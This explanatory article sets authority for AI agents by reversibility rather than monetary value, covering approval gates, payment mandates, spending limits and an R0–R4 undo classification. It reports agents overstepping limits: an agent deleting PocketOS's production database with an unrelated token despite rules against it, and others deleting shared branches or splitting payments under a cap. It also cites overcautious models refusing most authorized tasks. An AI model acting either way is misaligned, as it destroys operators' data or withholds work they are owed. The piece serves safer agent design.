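# Setting an AI agent's authority by how reversible its actions are, rather than by their monetary value

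## What it means to give an agent graded authority

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on outside systems by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a program or service the model can use, such as a payment system, a mail server or a database. A tool call is a single request to a tool, including its arguments, such as "refund order 4417" or "delete file X". Whoever deploys an agent must decide which calls it may make alone and which need a further check. An agent has graded authority when it can take some actions freely but faces progressively stronger checks on others.

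Many such schemes use spending limits like those in an office, where a clerk can approve small sums and a manager can approve large ones. But some of the most damaging things an agent can do, such as deleting a table of orders or publishing a customer's address, require no spending. The alternative is to base the checks on whether anyone can undo the action, how many people and systems it affects, and whether the agent has done anything like it before.

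### One refund, from proposal to effect

An agent on an online shop's support desk might answer customers by e-mail, issue refunds and maintain the order database. A customer writes that a €180 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the customer and the order, reads the refund policy and decides on a full refund.

At this point no money has moved. The model has only produced structured text containing the name of the refund tool, an order number, an amount and a payment method. The program that runs the agent receives this text and can execute the call or hold it for as long as a check takes. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes what happens next, using the example of cancelling a customer's order. The run records an interruption instead of executing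 the call, then returns the pending call and a saved copy of the run's state. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from the saved state, even if the review takes hours.

After approval, the request goes to the payment service with a credential, the key or token that identifies the agent to the service. The service runs its own checks and updates its records. €180 leaves the shop's account, the customer gets a notice, and the agent receives a confirmation as text. The agent then marks the order as refunded and closes the ticket.

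If the refund was a mistake, those later steps now depend on it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, contrast this with a chatbot's mistake, which a reader can notice and discard before it changes anything outside the conversation.

### Permission and approval

The refund call needed both permission and approval. Permission means that the agent's credentials allow this kind of call, and approval means that this particular call may go ahead now. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* and reserve "approval" for confirmation by a user or an appointed reviewer, though in deployed systems a fixed rule or a second model can also approve a call. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) already had separate glossary entries for "permission" and "prescript", a rule that someone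 must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

An agent can have permission to make a tool call that should still be refused. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a simulated support desk whose refund tool checks that the order exists and has not been refunded, and that the amount is above zero and no larger than the order total. The tool does not check eligibility, so an agent that issues a refund long after the refund window closed will succeed, although any approver who had read the policy should have stopped it.

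*LedgerAgent* (2026) puts a policy check before an agent's writes. In one trace, the agent proposed refunding $989.70 to a customer's credit card. The check sent the call back because the customer had paid with a gift card, and policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent explained the rule, the customer accepted, and the agent resubmitted the call with the gift card's number. The second call passed because of the new payment method, with the same amount and the same agent credentials as the first.

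Approval should apply to a specific call with its arguments, so a general yes to "refunds" is not enough. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each approval request to name the specific action and its key details, so that the user authorizes something concrete. Approval also applies only at the time it is given. Zhou and Zhang point out that a contact's details can change while a message waits in a queue, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. In the shop, a retry after a lost confirmation could pay the €180 twice. Permission in one system also doesn't carry over to another, so an agent allowed to read a customer's address still needs separate permission to send it to anyone.

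The old principle of least privilege covers how much permission an agent should hold in the first place. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts the principle to agents by limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorization for anything beyond it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends it to individual arguments, such as the recipient or the amount. The support agent would then see only one customer's orders, and only while that customer's ticket is open.

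Approval is still necessary under least privilege, because the permissions an agent needs change from task to task. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding agent asked to summarise the open issues in one code repository on GitHub. It needs two read-only tools. A broad access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. A narrow token would remove that excess, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires the agent to write code. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also warns that permissions in a chain may each look harmless but together create a risk that reviewing them one at a time misses. The support agent, for example, must read customer records and send e-mail, and with those two permissions it can leak the records.

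### Asking every time, or never

Requiring a person to approve every tool call would produce too many requests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did harmless tasks and made 8,761 tool calls. Stopping at each call would have meant about seven approvals per task, and a simple rule that separates reading from writing reduced this to about 1.6. The recordings come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents now work for much longer stretches, so seven is probably low for current use. Even at seven, a support desk with 300 tickets a day would produce about 2,000 requests, and people who face that many stop reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

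Frequent requests for approval can work when the approver is already in the conversation. The retail agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, must list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. Each confirmation takes the customer a few seconds and concerns one order. This catches misheard requests but does not prevent a refund that the customer wants and the shop does not owe.

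Requiring no approvals does nothing to prevent an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites two from the company's internal log: one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another attempted changes to the structure of a live database. Both agents took more initiative than the user intended, and neither was under attack. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a more damaging case, if the press account is right, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

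Models left to decide when to stop can stop too rarely or too often. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and server administration. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacked an input, confirmation or authorization it needed; in the other 24, the authorized tasks, it had everything it needed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, carried out 92% of the authorized tasks but stopped in 51% of the hazardous scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% of the hazardous scenarios but carried out 29% of the authorized tasks. When given written instructions to be careful, some models completed almost none of the authorized tasks; GPT-4o's total fell from 19 of 24 to one.

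A check outside the model, run before each tool call, did better on both counts. With it, all seven models stopped in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 92% of the authorized tasks. The test had only 24 authorized tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. Still, they suggest that a deployer can reduce mistakes and still get most of the work done.

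*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows, has three levels of agent authority, none of which depends on an amount of money. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent can read, and can edit within the user's own workflow and data directories, without confirmation. It needs the user's approval to submit any workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, since such a write could alter the agent's own permission settings. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

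### Four criteria, and where they disagree

A scheme with levels needs some way to sort actions into them. The most familiar way is by amount, the sum of money that an action moves or commits. A value limit is a rule that requires approval above a stated sum. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a typical one, a support policy that lets the agent offer a small goodwill credit but requires Finance to approve a larger refund. In the coffee-grinder shop, the agent could issue a €10 credit on its own but would need approval for a €900 refund.

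An action's reversibility is how fully anyone can undo its effects, who can do it, and how much effort or money it takes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) contrasts drafting an e-mail with sending it to an outsider, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. Much of what an agent does falls between these extremes. For example, a shop may recover a mistaken refund, but only with the customer's cooperation or after a dispute.

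An action's blast radius is the people, records and systems it could affect, directly or through dependencies. The call that deletes one order record can differ by only one argument from the call that deletes the whole table. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team in which a user asked an agent to "get rid of" a specific record and the agent deleted the entire table. Dependencies make the blast radius hard for an agent to see while it is working on a task. Anthropic lists an agent's honest but mistaken belief that a resource shared with other people exists only for testing as one cause of dangerous actions.

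Novelty is how far an action differs from what this agent has done before with approval. The support agent's four-hundredth refund to the card used for the order is routine, but its first refund to a foreign bank account is new, even if the sum is the same. One earlier approval is weak evidence that a similar action is safe. Anthropic found that its automated approver sometimes allowed a dangerous action because someone had approved a similar one earlier in the session.

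Practitioners already mix these criteria. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on its read or write access, reversibility, required account permissions and financial impact. The list omits novelty, but the guide makes a similar point elsewhere when it recommends human oversight of high-stakes actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

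Mixing would be easy if the criteria usually agreed. Suppose that the shop also lets its agent order supplies, and compare four actions.

| Action | Amount | Can the shop undo it? | Blast radius | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy €4,000 of packaging from a supplier that accepts returns for 30 days | High | Yes, for 30 days, at the cost of return shipping | The shop | Routine monthly order |
| E-mail a customer's invoice to the wrong address | None | No | One customer | Looks like any other e-mail |
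| Shorten the return period for every order in the database | None directly | Yes, with a saved copy, but not the refusals already sent | Every recent customer | First time |
| Refund €12 to a card that did not pay for the order | Low | Only if the recipient cooperates | The shop and one customer | First time |

A value limit of €100 would stop only the packaging order, which is the easiest of the four to reverse.

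A rule based on reversibility alone can restrict an agent too much. Waghmare and Sufi treat the delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. By that standard every reply to a customer is irreversible, and a rule that sent all irreversible actions to an approver would stop the support agent from doing the main part of its job. The default gate in Waghmare and Sufi's own software asks for approval before any such delivery. However, they do not intend reversibility to replace severity, authorization or field-specific limits, and they note that an action the agent can later remedy may still do serious harm in the meantime.

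An approver also needs different information for each criterion. The amount is usually a number in the call's arguments, and any program can compare it with a limit. Other criteria depend on facts about the shop, such as whether a usable backup exists, which other systems read the table, and whether the agent has paid that card before. Someone has to record these facts before an approver can use them.

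## Limits set by amount of money, and what they miss

Value limits are much older than AI agents. Many companies keep a table of signing authority, which lists the most that someone in each job may commit without asking a more senior person. The coffee-grinder shop might let a support clerk refund up to €100 and the head of support up to €1,000, with the owner deciding on anything larger. Such tables usually have separate rows for purchases, refunds, hiring and legal settlements, so even in an office the amount is rarely the only criterion. They also rely on the judgment of the people who use them. A clerk who finds a €40 refund suspicious can ask a colleague about it, even though the table doesn't require it.

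Banks enforce payment card limits automatically. When a customer pays, the merchant's payment processor sends the amount to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines the payment before the merchant releases the goods. Companies can add their own rules. Visa offers controls for business cards, including one that blocks online purchases above a chosen amount and another that blocks every purchase in chosen countries.

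An agent's deployer can turn a signing table into similar rules for the agent. Xebia's *Cedar policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* gives an example with three expense tools, for amounts under $50, from $50 to $200, and above $200. The model reads these ranges in the tools' descriptions and usually follows them. A rule outside the model rejects any call to the small-expense tool for $50 or more, so the limit holds even when the model calls the wrong tool.

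### How payment systems limit an agent's spending

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, now develops it, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

In AP2, a user authorizes an agent through a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and will be away when they go on sale. The agent drafts these conditions, and the user signs them on a screen that no language model controls, which creates an open mandate. Once tickets are available, the agent signs a closed mandate for a specific order and presents both mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to check the order against the user's conditions. The credential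 provider, which supplies the card details or other means of payment, must check the payment, as must any card network involved. Each company must use ordinary program code for these checks, even if it uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that a user can set on the payment. They include a range for a single amount, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and which payees, payment methods and dates it may use. The budget check is a running sum. If the agent has already made payments $a_1, \dots, a_n$ under a budget $B$, a new payment $a$ passes only if

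$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n + a \le B.$$

A sample mandate allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one named merchant within an hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase.

The card networks' own programmes also put the amount first. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires every purchase intent to include a decline threshold (an amount and a currency), a description and an expiry time. The merchant's name and the quantity are optional. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, has programs check the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but not the product's brand, colour or size, which only provide context. In one of its examples, a user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. An agent that bought a racket in the wrong size there for $290 would pass those checks.

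Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, has a Policy feature that checks tool calls of any kind against rules the deployer writes in a language called Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets only a user named John issue refunds, of "$500 or less". The rule itself tests for amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. A newer kind of rule can also use the history of the session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes one that blocks transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000, so if each transfer is 1,000, the third is blocked.

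### Why the amount is a useful criterion

A program can check the amount in a payment call without analyzing why the agent is making it. This matters because an ordinary Cedar rule can use only the call's input parameters and the identity of the caller and tool, according to AWS's *Policy schema constraints*. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) calls an attempt to spend $450 under a $400 mandate "the easy case", since the authorization fails. It fails whether the agent misread a price or followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

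A payment can be checked against a limit only if both use the same unit. AP2 defines the range for a payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that read this as cents would block any payment above about one dollar.

Amounts of money can also be added together, whereas there is no obvious way to add a deleted file to a misdirected e-mail. A budget therefore limits the total an agent can spend, however many payments it makes and however poor its judgment is. An owner who can afford to lose €500 can give an agent a €500 budget without first measuring how often it makes mistakes, and none of the other criteria gives such a guarantee with so little work.

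The law already divides many losses by amount. In the United States, a consumer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized credit card use, and EU rules set a similar €50 limit for many payments made with a lost or stolen card. AP2's signed mandates are meant to help payment networks settle who bears a loss, because they record what the user allowed and what the agent bought. The protocol leaves the resolution of disputes to others. A mandate may also count against the user, since a purchase within its conditions is hard to call unauthorized.

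### Actions without a price: the Railway deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The database ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Both companies have published first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when nobody knew whether the data would be recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the recovery.

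The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the delete command and the identifier of the production volume, which held the live data.

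Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could delete anything. He and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says Railway had no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can cover just one environment. He concedes that Crane's token had the widest access possible and that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone should not have worked on a production volume. But the three types differ in how much of an account they cover, and Abdelwahab does not describe any of them as limited to managing domains.

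The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume. He reports that Railway kept them in the volume itself, and he cites its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS went back to the newest copy he could restore, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails while renters arrived to collect cars.

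Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer had set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post on 27 April, which is reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). So the deletion was reversible, but only by Railway, and for more than a day PocketOS had no way to find that out.

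Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. An employee had explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

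Even a spending limit of zero would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, because its request contained no amount. Someone could have estimated beforehand what losing three months of reservations would cost, but they would have had to record that estimate separately, as a fact about the database. Written instructions did not help either. Crane had project rules against destructive commands, and when he questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the rest of the account.

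### Payments split to stay below the limit

A limit on single payments does not cap their total. If the shop requires approval above €100, an agent can spend €900 in ten payments of €90 without asking anyone. People split transactions deliberately often enough that US law addresses it. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. An agent might split an order without intending to evade the limit. It could receive an error message that the order exceeds the limit, treat this as a technical obstacle and place two smaller orders.

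The obvious remedy is a budget for the total, but its strength depends on who keeps the running sum and when the sum restarts. AWS tracks both spending and the number of calls separately for each session, and it warns that a caller who chooses the session identifier can reset the limit on calls by starting a new session. The length of the window also matters. Under the rule that blocks transfers when their total reaches 3,000 in five minutes, an agent could send two transfers of 1,000, wait slightly more than five minutes and send two more. Repeating this for a day would move roughly 570,000. Another AWS example sets a cap of 60,000 over 24 hours, which prevents this within a single session.

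Replacing a mandate can also reset the count of what an agent has spent. Dakota, which provides payment services for agents, describes this flaw in its own earlier design. To change a limit, a customer had to cancel the mandate and create another, which silently gave the agent a fresh budget. If an agent had spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 when its owner raised the limit to 20,000, it could have spent another 20,000, for a total of 29,000. Dakota now carries past spending over, so the agent would have 11,000 left.

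Several parties may each keep a separate total of an agent's spending. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a code example that an outside contributor wrote for AP2, shows an agent shopping at several merchants with one $100 budget. Each merchant knows only its own sales, so each can conclude that the full $100 is still available, and three merchants could together accept $300. Version 0.2 of AP2 assigns the payment checks to the credential provider and the network, which can track an agent across merchants. The problem could still occur if a mandate allowed payment methods from two providers that do not share their records.

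A limit can be wrong even when the payments are added up correctly. Dakota finds that customers often confuse a shared cap with a cap for each payee. With three payees, a monthly cap of 10,000 allows 10,000 in total if it is shared, but 30,000 if it applies to each payee. A deployer can avoid most of these errors by keeping one running total per owner, outside any session or mandate, and counting every payment against it before the money is sent. The same kind of counter can limit deleted records or sent messages.

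### Costs that arrive after the call

Some calls commit money without stating how much. An agent that starts cloud servers specifies their type and number, and the provider charges for as long as they run. At $30 an hour, a server that the agent starts for a one-hour test but leaves running for three weeks costs about $15,000. Billing data usually lag behind use by some hours, and a cloud budget often only sends a warning unless the customer has set up an automatic shutdown.

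A limit set by amount can also miss costs in the shop. If the support agent e-mails a customer a code for 50% off, the call contains a percentage but no amount of money for the limit to check. If the customer posts the code on a discount forum, the cost depends on how many strangers use it before someone notices. Similarly, a free trial that turns into a subscription costs nothing on the day the agent accepts it.

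Payment services have dealt with part of this problem. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, Amazon's payment feature for agents lets the deployer give each session a budget and an expiry time, and denies further payments once either runs out. For services that charge by use, such as computing, an agent can now agree to a maximum price instead of a fixed one, according to The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. Fees can make a payment larger than the amount requested, so Dakota counts a payment of 100 with a fee of 10 as 110.

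A spending ceiling works if the seller accepts it and stops the service when spending reaches it. If the seller does not, the deployer can limit the arguments in the tool call that determine the later cost, such as the machine type, the number of machines or the number of times a customer can use a discount code. The deployer can also limit the hours of use by setting an automatic shutdown time. A program can check these limits, but someone has to work out in advance which arguments determine the cost of each tool.

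### Equal sums that differ in finality

A payment is final when the payer can no longer get the money back without the recipient's agreement. How soon this happens depends on the payment method, so one €200 payment can take months longer to become final than another. In a pull payment, such as a card purchase or a direct debit, the recipient collects the money from the payer's account, and the rules usually let the payer object later. In a push payment, such as a bank transfer, the payer sends the money and has fewer rights afterwards.

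| Payment method | How the payer can recover the money | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard purchase | Chargeback through the card's issuer, for fraud, missing or faulty goods, or a wrong amount | Usually 120 days |
| Euro direct debit, standard (Core) scheme | Refund from the payer's own bank, without giving a reason | 8 weeks, or 13 months if the payer never authorized it |
| US bank debit (ACH) | Return of an unauthorized debit through the payer's bank | 60 days for consumers, two banking days for businesses |
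| Instant transfer in euros or through the US FedNow service | Request to the recipient, who can normally refuse | No right to a refund for a mistake |
| Bitcoin | New payment from the recipient | None, once the network has confirmed the payment |

Each of these rules has exceptions that matter for agents. A chargeback does not cover a buyer who ordered the wrong thing. If the agent buys the wrong grinder under a valid mandate and the merchant delivers it, the remedy is the merchant's returns policy or, for consumers in the EU, the right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. Business buyers do not have this right to withdraw. Euro direct debits have a separate scheme for businesses, which gives no refund for a debit the payer authorized.

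An instant euro transfer must reach the recipient within ten seconds, which leaves almost no time to catch a mistake. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who send money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. This does not cover simple errors, and it is unclear how a bank would treat a claim in which the fraudster deceived an agent rather than the account holder.

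Cryptocurrency has no bank that can return a payment. Recipients of large Bitcoin payments usually wait for six blocks, about an hour, after which a reversal is practically impossible. According to AWS, Amazon's payment feature uses wallets that hold stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can sometimes freeze the funds, but the payer has no general right to demand this. The session budget is therefore the owner's main protection for stablecoin payments, whereas an owner who pays by card also has the right to a chargeback.

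A value limit also ignores the direction of a payment. It treats a €200 purchase by card and a €200 refund to a card the same. Chargebacks protect the cardholder, so the shop can use one to dispute the purchase but not to recover a refund that its agent sent by mistake.

AP2 lets a user account for some of these differences by restricting the payment methods as well as the amount. Its example allows both a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If one spending limit covers both, the agent could choose the payment that is harder to reverse. The user could instead sign two mandates, one for up to €500 by card and another for up to €50 by instant transfer.

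## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

Banks and card networks publish how long a payer has to get money back, but most other tools come with no such rule. If an agent edits a file, closes a browser tab or removes someone's access to a folder, the deployer has to work out what undoing it would take. Waghmare and Sufi offer a procedure that sorts each tool call into one of five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4, and gives each class a default policy. The examples in this table come from the coffee-grinder shop.

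| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Look up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | The party that acted puts back the recorded earlier state | Edit a private note in a system that keeps old versions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable substitute at a limited cost | Order packaging that the supplier will take back | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
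| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Take the shop's website offline | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | E-mail an invoice to the wrong address | Never act alone |

A person can still authorize an R4 call. Waghmare and Sufi's published software is simpler than the table. By default, it requests approval at R2, R3 and R4, and leaves the agent's existing rules in force at R0 and R1.

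### From a tool to a class

A class describes a call made by a particular party in a particular environment. Whoever assigns the class assumes that the call succeeds and does what the agent asked, since a malfunctioning tool is a separate problem. They then list the call's effects and classify the call by the worst one.

A change is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
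2. The party that acted can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may record the old state without giving anyone a way to restore it. If the old state can't be restored, the change can still be R2 when a known further action gives an acceptable result and someone can state in advance how much money or effort it will take. The change is R3 when recovery depends on another person or on effort without a clear limit, and R4 when recovery is impossible.

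In the PocketOS deletion, only Railway could restore the data, so the call was R3 at best. PocketOS didn't know Railway could do this, so a careful label beforehand would have been R4. Railway later added a 48-hour undo window for deletions through the API, but that would not bring the call down to R1, because the database is offline until someone restores it and the scheme puts changes to availability in R3.

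The same tool can fall into different classes depending on its arguments. Each tool starts with a base class for the broadest thing it can do, and an ordered list of rules can lower the class for narrower uses. A file editor, for instance, drops to R0 when the agent asks only for a preview. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class stands. Waghmare and Sufi advise writing each rule to match a narrow, safe form of the call, because searching for dangerous words misses too much. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes.

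Backups can also lower an action's class. A deployer who wants to treat a file edit as R1 declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The software must confirm the saved copy before the call runs, and if it can't, the call goes back to its original class. A copy of a private file can't justify a lower class for a payment, a change of access rights or an automatic process that the edit sets off. The classifier checks only that someone has declared and confirmed the backup. It doesn't make the backup and can't check whether it is complete.

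A call meant to deliver content to outsiders stays R4 even if there is a backup. When a notification is only a side effect, such as an automatic notice that a document has changed, Waghmare and Sufi classify the underlying change and ignore the notice. They admit that a reviewer who counts every notice would assign higher classes.

Similar schemes are more lenient about messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes (no change, reversible, compensable and irreversible) and counts a sent e-mail as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate a screen, does the same for a mistaken notification. This is right for some e-mails, such as one that gives the wrong delivery date, but a correction doesn't help a customer whose address the shop has sent to a stranger. A fixed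 rule about arguments can hardly separate these cases, because the difference lies in the text of the message, so R4 is the safer label for a tool that can send anything to anyone.

A tool that nobody has classified also gets R4. If that label is too strict, someone has to give an unnecessary approval, but an unknown tool wrongly treated as R0 could delete a database before anyone reviewed the action. The strict default works best when deployers classify their common tools soon, because unnecessary approvals add up.

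### The hints that tools already carry

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A program that offers tools through MCP, called a server, can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world.

According to a blog post from the standard's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), missing hints default to the worst case, so a tool with no hints is assumed to modify data, possibly destructively, to be unsafe to repeat, and to interact with outside systems. Hosts must also distrust hints from untrusted servers, since a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files.

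Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that even an accurate hint cannot specify how to undo or compensate for a call, or how to check whether a call took effect after its reply was lost. In July 2026 they collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry. About 26% of the tools had no hints, but one publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool, supplied 45% of the sample. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% had no hints in a sample of 2,766 tools, in which each server had annotated either all its tools or none.

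Most hosts ignore the destructive hint. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced an ordinary tool call through 41 open-source hosts and agent toolkits and found that the hint changed nothing in 39 of them. Most of the 39 never prompted the user, and the rest did so regardless of the hint.

Yao and colleagues also paired 269 destructive tools with 25 host applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. They estimated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application followed the worst-case defaults and asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive. But users would also get many more prompts. For tools that looked destructive at first screening but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

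Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with the labels in their public registry, which classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They found comparable hints for 481 of the tools. They converted the hints to labels by assigning R0 to tools marked read-only and R4 to other tools that reach the outside world. Tools confined to a closed system got R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints gives R2.

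The translated hints differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools, being stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Under a policy that requires approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would add an approval requirement for 41 tools and remove it for 20. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had hints that translated to R0.

### How far to trust the labels

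These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the registry, which Waghmare and Sufi drafted with the help of AI. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything count as irreversible. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its argument rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the software applies the rules as written but not whether the rules are right.

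Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including every one in R1 and R2. Two remained unrated for lack of evidence. The ratings for 75 of the other 148 tools matched the registry.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

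The labels at the extremes were fairly reliable, but only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable kept its label. R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking, so if the review is right, very few of the registry's tools qualify for that by default.

The review was not independent, though, because Sufi co-authored the scheme and 139 of the 148 ratings were AI suggestions that he approved in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool R0 and missed an option that writes the results to a file. The 50.7% match therefore does not measure either side's accuracy.

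Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders could see the change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. The answers depend on the deployment as much as on the tool. A public registry can save a deployer some reading, but the deployer still has to check the three conditions for R1 on their own systems.

### When the undo command does not undo

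Waghmare and Sufi also carried out actions and tried to reverse them. They chose cases to test particular claims, usually with two small samples each, so the results show that certain failures happen but not how often.

Several tests used Git, which records the history of a set of files as a series of commits. The commit tool had an R1 rating in the registry because a soft reset, a standard Git command, undoes the last commit. This worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files and the branch but not the markers Git uses to recognize a merge in progress. Committing again would then record an ordinary change, and the history would no longer show that the branches had been joined.

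The same undo had a worse result when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. It went back one commit, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. A check that refused the undo unless the newest commit was the agent's prevented this.

A failure in SQLite, a small database program, is harder to notice. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both the table and the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the database before and after would have passed.

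An agent's change to existing values was harder to undo, because the database had already committed it by the time the call returned and a rollback command had nothing to cancel. Saving the old value beforehand solved this. The undo then restored the old value only if nobody had changed the row since the agent did.

For text files, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit after a colleague had edited the same file:

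| Method | Colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague changed the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy of the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge, removing only the agent's edit | Removes the edit and keeps the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone |

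Each result held for all four sample files. When a method leaves the file unchanged, the agent's mistake stays until a person corrects it. Correcting it by hand is slower than a full restore, but nobody loses work.

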